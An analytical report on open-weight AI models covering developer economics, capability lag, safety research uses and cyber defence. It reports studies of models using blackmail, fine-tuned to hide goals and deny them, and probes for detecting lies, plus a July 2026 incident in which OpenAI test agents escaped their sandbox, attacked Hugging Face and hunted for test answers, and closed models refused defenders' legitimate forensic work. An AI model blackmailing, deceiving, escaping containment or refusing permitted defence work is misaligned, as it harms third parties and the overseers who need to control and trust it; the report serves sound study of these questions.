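Software maintainers merge outsiders' patches, but Qwen's developer merges hardly any of the model's 151,000 derivatives back into it. Fine-tuning makes small changes to a great many parameters, and two useful sets of changes can interfere with each other when combined. Averaging the weights of several versions sometimes works if they share a base model. But by the time outsiders have produced something worth merging, the developer is often training a new base model, which the old changes don't fit.

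People who make derivative models often don't want to share them with the original developer. A bank that fine-tunes an Alibaba model on its own records will not send Alibaba those records, and doing so would mainly benefit a competitor of the bank. Alibaba can learn which uses are popular by studying published derivatives, but this is more market research than shared development.

More improvements come back through shared software tools. In April 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that the software it used to serve its models had grown out of an early copy of vLLM, an open-source project. It had changed the copy so much that it could not easily publish the whole thing, a common problem with private forks. It promised instead to contribute separate components and improvements to existing projects, as collaborators on ordinary software do.

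Developers that publish their methods can benefit from what others publish in turn, though the exchange is looser, as it is in science. Moonshot learned from DeepSeek's papers and published its own work on Muon, which anyone, including DeepSeek, was free to use. Publishing doesn't guarantee that a developer will get anything useful back, and developers that publish nothing will often benefit from others' papers too.

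Open release may also bring in money. Z.AI had revenue of $105 million in 2025, which had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its market value was $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and $65 billion in July. Free models have probably helped Z.AI find customers, but investors may have bought its shares simply because it was the first major Chinese AI company they could invest in on the stock market.

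A company that releases a model's weights also gives up some of the revenue from it. After K3 came out, Moonshot had so many customers that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. Once a model's weights are public, customers who are turned away can go to another host, which keeps the fee and may learn from how they use the model. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* describes how a Chinese model may run on American chips in an American company's data centre, with another firm adapting it for the customer. All of these companies can earn money from a model that Moonshot or Alibaba paid to train.

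### How far behind the followers are

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.AI released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI tested it on software, science, mathematics and cybersecurity and found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

Epoch AI calculates how far open models lag behind closed ones on average, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its latest general estimate, published on 29 May 2026, is four months for the period since January. In October 2025 it put the average at three months. The difference is too small to prove that open models are falling back, but they have clearly stopped gaining quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

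The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's index and finds GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
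|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own set of tests | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can train towards a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accident when its questions leak into the training data. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on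 PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench's tasks may also be harder, which would widen the gap, but the higher estimates of the lag seem closer to what a user with a new problem would notice. The lag in cyber ability is about the same.

None of these figures measures how long the lag would be if nobody published weights or methods. Even then, followers could hire people from the leaders, work out methods from hints and distil closed models. Openness also lets followers learn from each other. Moonshot and Z.AI did not have to rediscover what DeepSeek had published, which probably saved them months, though no one has measured how many.

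### Who uses open models and who gets paid

Most public figures on usage come from companies that route customers' requests to models from many developers. Traffic through OpenRouter, the best known of these companies, grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter's traffic from May to September 2025. MIT Sloan reports that closed models handled close to 80% of the tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Nagle, who also worked on the $8.8 trillion estimate of open-source software's value, is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of closed models. He pointed out that OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between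 models and are therefore more willing to try open ones, so the closed share of the whole market was probably even higher.

Open models have since gained a much larger share of usage. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put them at 69.1% of the tokens he could classify on OpenRouter in mid-2026. On Vercel's gateway, their share rose from about 11% in April to 29% in June and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research.

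Spending has shifted toward open models more slowly. In June open models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway but brought in just under 4% of the money, so a closed model's token cost about ten times as much on average. In July the open share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* attributes over 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.AI, whose customers were paying more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token. At least some businesses now choose open models for reasons other than a very low price.

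Vercel and OpenRouter both earn money when customers use many models, and investors have their own reasons to promote a growing market. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the world's spending on running language models. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT don't use either gateway, and a few very large customers could change the shares in a month. The figures are good evidence that heavy users of these services have moved routine work to open models, but weak evidence about everyone else.

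Openness may not have caused all the extra use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. That compares different models, so it does not show what happens when the same model becomes cheaper. But Taboga finds that people used both open and closed models more in the eighteen months after R1, which suggests that open models added to total use instead of just replacing closed ones. Of the three kinds of speed, wider use has the most direct evidence.

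### Whether the frontier moves sooner

The best models are closed. Since 2023 every model at the frontier of the Capabilities Index has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, while the strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in July 2026, but ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If open release advances the frontier, it must do so mainly because closed laboratories borrow from open work and respond to competition from it.

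AI developers have borrowed a great deal from each other's published research and open-source software. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google had published, and in 2020 it chose PyTorch, an open-source library from Facebook, as its standard training software. Keller Jordan joined OpenAI after publicly posting Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. In 2022 DeepMind published its Chinchilla results, which showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction among the largest advances in the field.

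Competition has a less certain effect. Taboga reports that American companies responded to K3 with a rapid series of product releases, and some models may have come out weeks earlier as a result. Free models have not visibly discouraged spending on frontier AI, although Bostrom had worried that firms would invest less if they could not keep their inventions to themselves. Investors briefly seemed to share that worry after R1, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, but demand for AI chips did not decline.

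To compare published methods with released weights, it helps to know how much methods matter at all. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the computing a developer saves by using better methods to reach the same ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and fitted this equation:

C = k · ln(F) + b

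A model's capability C can be written as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is the number of calculations in its training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. k is an estimated 0.168, and b rose by an estimated 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Frontier capability as a whole was rising by 0.55 a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the gain.

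These numbers are very uncertain. The yearly factor ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which models were used to estimate k. Even this measurement of algorithmic progress depended on an open-weight developer, since all of those models came from Meta's Llama families, where enough data existed on models of different sizes trained in the same way.

Followers may improve faster than this. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. According to a critical reply, that result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used enormous amounts of computing inefficiently and were easy to beat. Both points can be right, since followers do gain by avoiding another developer's inefficiency.

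The equation also gives a rough idea of how far good methods have spread. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. A follower with equally good methods that trained with a tenth of the leader's computing would score 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39, lower on the capability scale. The leader gains 0.55 a year, so the follower would be about eight months behind. Most estimates of the actual lag are the same or shorter, so either the followers' methods must be nearly as good as the leaders' or distillation must be making up the difference.

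Anthropic's recent disclosures support the view that methods matter more than outsiders had assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by the company's chief science officer, gives training figures that laboratories rarely share. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25, so these far more capable models used less than five times as much.

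Kaplan also compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index. The improvement came from the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so better methods do not account for all of the improvement, but researchers first had to discover that using computing power this way would work.

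For frontier development, a published method probably matters more than published weights. A leading laboratory has little use for a finished model weaker than its own, but it can apply a good method to a much larger training run. Some methods even work better at that scale, so publishing them helps the richest laboratories most, although everyone benefits. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the older design that the Transformer replaced needed 6 times as much computing to match it in very small training runs, and 28 times as much in runs a hundred times larger. The researchers extrapolated this to about 91 times at the scale Google used in 2017.

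Followers and ordinary users, by contrast, gain more from a released model than from a paper. Most of the ten groups in the earlier example could not use a paper on base training because they could not afford the computers, but they could start work on a downloaded model the same day.

However, Kaplan's evidence is about algorithms in general, and Anthropic does not publish most of its own. OpenAI did not publish the training method for o1, which was probably the biggest advance since Chinchilla. DeepSeek published its method for R1 four months after o1 came out, when OpenAI already had a working one. The published work that has most clearly advanced the frontier came from Google and DeepMind between 2017 and 2022, and neither the Transformer nor Chinchilla required anyone to release a frontier model's weights.

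## Safety research and cyber defence with open weights

Safety researchers and network defenders download the same weights as companies trying to catch up with the leading AI developers. Researchers and defenders could do some of their work just as well through a developer's service, so the safety case for releasing weights depends on the work they couldn't do as well without them.

### What researchers need the weights for

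Anyone with an account can test how a model behaves. For the 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers put models in scenarios where blackmail would help them reach a goal. DeepSeek-R1 used blackmail in 79% of the main trials, according to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an online analysis of 521 safety papers and posts. The researchers could test closed models such as Claude Opus 4 in the same way, because they only had to send text and read the replies.

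A closed service returns a model's reply and sometimes the probabilities of particular words. Finding out how the model arrived at that reply takes more access. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, which the next layer works from. Someone with the weights can record the activations, change them and see whether the reply changes. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that open weights are enough for many questions about a model's internals, but that questions about the effects of training text often also require the training data and copies of the model saved at different points in training.

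Researchers also retrain models to test explanations of their behaviour. If they suspect that learning from insecure code makes a model behave badly in general, they can train one copy on insecure code and another on sound code, and compare the two. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, but *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that these services reveal little about the fine-tuning process, which limits the scientific value of the results.

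Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 258 papers that needed a model's weights. About 67% involved fine-tuning and 27% involved examining a model's internals. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing except prompt them. The only eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned a closed model came from a separate search. A minority of this research was about safety. In one such study, researchers edited individual layers of a model and found that even small changes in one layer could produce harmful replies about subjects such as biotechnology and finance.

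Open weights also let other people repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) checked 74,029 papers on language technology against the dates on which developers retired their models. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its developer had marked for retirement, and 34.3% on one that had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had shut down. Missing version details often made the problem worse, since only 14% of the papers' references to closed models gave the exact version.

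| Research task | Developer's service | Weights | Weights, data and saved training copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and grade the replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record or change activations | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Retrain the model by a chosen method | Limited | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat an experiment years later | Only if the developer still runs that version | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to the training text | No | Rarely | Yes |

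### What they have found

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B until they were misaligned, then looked for attention heads that contributed to the bad replies. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one word to another.

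Some locations turned up in all three searches. Replacing the output of five selected heads in each copy with that of the original model reduced misaligned replies more than similar replacements elsewhere in the same layers. At three shared locations, activations transplanted from one copy also reproduced the corresponding head's effect in another. If this pattern is general, developers might be able to monitor a few known locations for signs of misalignment. But the three copies came from one small model, and the researchers say that new training runs and new prompts are still needed to test whether the pattern holds more widely.

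*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes for detecting lies in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether its reply is deceptive. One test used 90 politically sensitive questions that Chinese models are known to answer falsely. Another used models that the researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it.

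On the largest models, most probes had an AUROC above 0.90, meaning they would rate a randomly chosen deceptive reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.50. Probes this good could still raise many false alarms if lies were rare. Almost every probe worked better on larger models, so researchers with only small open models would have underestimated the method.

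The 90 questions worked because Chinese developers train their models to censor certain topics. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently know the facts. When asked to judge its own replies, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did. This method needs only prompting, while probes use less compute but require access to the weights. The best techniques for getting honest answers also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and on Qwen3.5-397B, which is over 100 times the size of the model in the emergent misalignment study.

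Naturally dishonest models are valuable because models trained to lie may not really be lying. A model fine-tuned to deny a secret may have learned only to produce the denial, without representing the truth internally. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the models that researchers have trained to lie and concludes that none of the open-weight ones came with good enough evidence of a hidden belief. This is a reason to be cautious about the second test in *Telling FIBS*, but not the first.

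### How much safety research uses open models

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* also tallies which models safety researchers use. It covers 330 papers from 2019 to 2025 whose models the author could identify, and compares them with the 93 with the most citations per year.

| Models used | All papers | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both open-weight and closed | 64.2% | 72.0% |
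| Open-weight only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed, through a public service | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Closed, inside the developer only | 1.8% | About 3% |

90% of the papers used at least one open-weight model. That overstates how many needed one, since researchers often just prompt an open model to compare it with a closed one. The figure also relies on a language model's classification of the papers and excludes laboratories' unpublished research. Even so, open-weight models are commonly used in the field, and the most influential researchers tend to use them alongside closed ones.

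The same analysis weakens the safety case for releasing the newest and largest models. Only 13 of the 477 contributions that the author could score depended on a frontier model for their main result. In interpretability, the study of how models work inside, 86.5% of papers needed either no model or one well behind the frontier. Of the open-weight models with a known size in Dong and colleagues' collection, half had 8 billion parameters or fewer, about a hundredth of GLM-5.3's total. A developer could probably delay publishing a powerful model's weights by a year without hindering most of this research much.

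The wait would hurt some research, such as studies of how lie-detecting probes improve with model size. It would also hurt research on controlling untrusted models, where 8.9% of papers needed frontier models, because researchers can't test supervision with a model too weak to get around it.

### Research inside closed laboratories

Laboratories that build frontier models can study them before anyone else, with full access to the weights and training data. Their staff contributed to 36.3% of the safety papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones, according to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* Better access may explain part of that difference, but money, fame and talented staff may too. The paper classes only a few results as dependent on frontier models. One is OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety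 rules before it answers. The researchers used o1, and outsiders could not have done the same work through the public service.

One of the best demonstrations of how access to weights helps safety research also came from a closed laboratory. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, led by researchers at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to deny doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only use the model through an API failed. Because only one team lacked that access, its failure could partly reflect the people on it, but the result supports the argument that a good audit needs more than prompting.

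Anthropic gave those three teams everything they needed without publishing the model, so it does not follow that the public needs the weights. Outsiders can get some of the same benefit if a developer invites them, and several developers have done so.

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Researchers from Berkeley and other institutions built it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped run it on their models. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, while most other models solved fewer than 15 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about Mythos Preview's abilities while Anthropic was restricting access to it.

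Invited researchers need the developer's permission, though, and often see only the model's outputs. Miller and colleagues note that developers could offer much deeper access through their services, but that this could expose trade secrets. A developer may also choose assessors it expects to get on with, or end the arrangement when the results are embarrassing. Open weights remove that dependence, because once people have downloaded a model such as Qwen, its developer, Alibaba, can't decide who studies it.

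### Models and tools made for researchers

Developers release a few models mainly for research. In 2023 the non-profit research group EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of 16 language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. It trained them on public text in the same order and saved 154 copies of each during training, so researchers can track how an ability or a bias develops. The Pythia team resumed training from saved copies of some models, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones in the remaining text, and found that the finished models showed less gender bias.

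In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's activations into many simpler parts, some of which match recognisable ideas. Hardly anyone could build a product on these tools alone, but publishing them spared other researchers the high cost of training so many.

Under the removal test, research was a primary rationale for both Pythia and Gemma Scope. EleutherAI would have had little reason to save 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model if nobody had wanted to study training. Pythia was meant for the science of language models in general, including safety, while Google DeepMind presented Gemma Scope specifically as help for safety researchers. But Gemma Scope depends on Google's release of Gemma 2, which Google also promoted to application developers.

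Most researchers use models that companies released for commercial reasons, so the safety benefit is a by-product. In Dong and colleagues' collection, 15,126 papers used a Meta model and 8,788 used one of Alibaba's Qwen models, while 1,274 used any model of about one billion parameters, the size class in which Pythia is among the most common. AuditBench, a safety project that gives models 14 hidden behaviours for investigators to discover, started from Meta's Llama 3.3.

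Open weights can benefit research greatly as a by-product of their release, but researchers have no say in whether the releases continue. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles and found that open-weight models appeared in 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models. Chinese models accounted for the recent growth, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. If Alibaba and DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, researchers could keep the models they already have, but those models would slowly become less like the ones in general use.

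### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face investigated an attack by an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools. The agent was OpenAI's. On 9 July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally stop dangerous hacking, to measure their full ability.

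The models had no direct internet access in the test environment and could only install software packages through JFrog's Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to break out, and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they ran the attack from an outside computer they had taken over. They got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then stole credentials and spread to other parts of the network. The intrusion lasted about four and a half days. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered achieved nothing, and the only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

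Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, the staff needed a model to read large amounts of real attack code. They first tried closed models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

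The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline, and identified the stolen credentials in hours instead of the usual days. It later helped decipher most of the agent's encrypted commands. None of the attack data or credentials left Hugging Face's systems during the analysis.

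Supporters of open models have since exaggerated what GLM-5.2 did. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) attributes Hugging Face's ability to fix the problem entirely to open models. Hugging Face itself credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis. Its staff ended the intrusion by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. They could have done this without a language model, though more slowly and with less idea of which credentials to replace. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

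The incident is also awkward for supporters of closed models, because OpenAI had kept the weights private and its models still attacked another company. But OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the prototype afterwards, which nobody could do with a model that strangers had already downloaded.

### A reason for the release or a by-product

Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about three weeks before the attack, so it could not have had this case in mind, though it might have hoped more generally that defenders would use the model. As with GLM-5.3, Z.AI would probably have released the model even if it had been useless to defenders, so the benefit to Hugging Face was a by-product of the release.

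The benefit of a release, like its marginal risk, depends on what else was available. DeepSeek V4-Pro was already public and might have handled much of the same analysis, perhaps less well. If so, the defenders' advantage came mostly from having some capable open-weight model, and less from GLM-5.2 itself. Supporters of openness who say a release adds nothing for attackers because similar models exist can't fairly give it full credit for helping defenders.

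This also matters for proposals to ban Chinese models in the United States. Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused. That isn't quite right, because American and European companies also publish weights, but Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker model during an emergency.

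### Whether vetted access would have done as well

OpenAI already had a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that gives approved security teams fewer refusals, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined in June, a closed model would probably have read the attack code, and might have done it better than GLM-5.2. The refusals resulted from how the developers had set up access, which they can change.

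Vetted access would also have had other disadvantages. The logs contained working credentials, which Hugging Face would have had to send to an outside company. If it had chosen OpenAI, it would unknowingly have sent the evidence to the company whose models were attacking it. A provider can also suspend an account by mistake during an attack. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but governments can cut off access to closed ones. The US government had just done so in June, when it used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards.

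Both options require preparation. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model and set it up on their own machines before an attack. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so a small company can't simply download one on the day of an attack. Renting access to GLM-5.2 from a hosting service avoids many refusals, but the company loses the privacy of running the model on its own machines.

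Closed developers have since made vetted access easier to get. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two levels of access for approved defenders. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how the company also began offering its models through established security firms. A hospital that already employs one of those firms may not need its own approval. For most defenders, this could be more useful than open weights they can't run.

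There is still demand for open models. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported in September that refusals were pushing security companies to combine several models and run open-weight ones themselves. A developer could in principle meet that demand by giving its weights only to vetted defenders, who would then have privacy and freedom from refusals, but a single leak would make the weights public.

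Attackers value the same freedom. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, the security company Palo Alto Networks described an attacker who gave an AI agent one command and let it choose targets, find suitable attack code and run it. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) reports that the attacker first tried Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but used them only for minor tasks and an open-weight DeepSeek model for the rest. Like Hugging Face, the attacker evidently turned to an open-weight model because other models' safeguards got in the way.

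### Whether broad access favours defenders

Two such cases can't show which side gains more. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes one of the more careful arguments that defenders do. He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack and can check it before release. He also argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI than defenders who are currently losing.

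Saxe's argument supports broad access to closed models at least as strongly as it supports open weights. He concedes that open models can be more useful to attackers than closed ones, because people can remove their safety training and fine-tune them for attacks. He therefore wants powerful cyber abilities to be widely available in closed models, where the developer can watch for abuse. He also wants American laboratories to release more open weights, but partly because he thinks abandoning that market would be risky.

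Companies that favour open weights took up the defenders' case in late July, when the chip company NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 120 partners, including Microsoft, Hugging Face and JFrog, whose Artifactory software had let the OpenAI models escape. The alliance wants defenders to have open frontier models that they can inspect, change and run themselves. It acknowledges that people can misuse open models, but argues that closed ones carry similar risks and that keeping weights private will not stop determined attackers.

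Much of the members' contribution consists of tools rather than models. NVIDIA published a framework for testing and tracing what agents do, Microsoft has a system that combines several models to find software flaws, and Hugging Face supplied a file format that prevents anyone from hiding malicious code among a model's weights. These tools make AI safer for the companies that use it. But people could use many of them with closed models too, so their value doesn't show that the weights of the most powerful models should be public.

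Dario Amodei disputed the general claim that same month in a post for Anthropic. He was answering an open letter from technology companies supporting open-weight models, and accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban them. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disagreed with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

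Amodei's main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily obtained materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. The attacker gains more because a model can speed up a larger share of the attacker's work. Suppose an attacker needs 100 days to design a pathogen and 20 to make it, while defenders need 20 days to design a vaccine and 400 to test, manufacture and distribute it. If AI makes design ten times faster for both, the attacker's total falls from 120 days to 30, but the defenders' falls only from 420 to 402, so equal access leaves the defenders worse off than before.

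Software defenders are better placed, because they can search their own code before publishing it and send a fix to millions of computers in a day. But open-source projects have a backlog of unfixed flaws, so a model that speeds up only the search for flaws could still help attackers more than defenders.

Biology is also where developers have the best chance of making open weights safer, by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them. Amodei himself describes recent research on this as potentially promising. If the methods work on large models, his example will support removing the dangerous biology from an open-weight model more than it supports keeping the whole model closed. Cyber skills are much harder to leave out, but cyber defence is also where defenders gain most from having the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that some models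 may be too dangerous to release with open weights even after safeguards, and that keeping others closed may hold back science or concentrate power.

Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question. These tests could show what a model can do for an attacker with its safeguards removed. They would be much less useful for predicting whether defenders will gain more than attackers because, as Saxe argues, that depends on who adopts the model and how fast.

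Both camps have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips on which people run open models, Hugging Face hosts the models, and many of the alliance's other members would like cheaper AI to build into their products. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Amodei notes that a ban would have protected American AI companies from competition, and says that this was never his goal. His opposition to a ban is some evidence of sincerity, but he supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Applying the same tests to all models would also burden open-weight developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and try again, but an open-weight developer has to change the model itself or keep it private.

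## Publishing research: safety findings, capability findings and the race

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights private can still publish what it learned while training it. At the frontier, whether to publish those findings is probably a more important decision than whether to release the weights. Some researchers have therefore proposed that laboratories compromise by publishing findings that make AI safer and withholding those that make it more capable.

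### What Bostrom would keep open

Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately, mainly by what it would do to the chances of keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Kind of openness | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can help, and every developer can use the results |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |
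| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, possibly harmful later | More developers end up close to the leader |

He worried about sharing science and source code because it removes differences between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. In his example, a developer needs six more months after finishing an AI to build and test ways to control it. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead has to skip it or let someone less careful overtake them. Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones, and some closed rivals are closer, so no leading laboratory could count on a six-month lead.

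A safety measure that slows an AI down creates the same difficulty. If a safe version runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer using it can stay competitive only while nobody else has the fast version.

Bostrom also saw how openness could help with control. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about whether their AI is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Outsiders may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product. But he expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so more openness about everything would speed up capability research more than safety research and leave less time to finish the safety work.

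He suggested that a project might publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop when it gets close, because early findings will have spread by then anyway. But a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not really promised to share anything. Stopping may also be harder than starting, which would be a reason to keep research private from the beginning.

### A race between two teams

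*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about close races into a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow progress, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

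Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices, and the model describes the point at which no team wants to change its choice.

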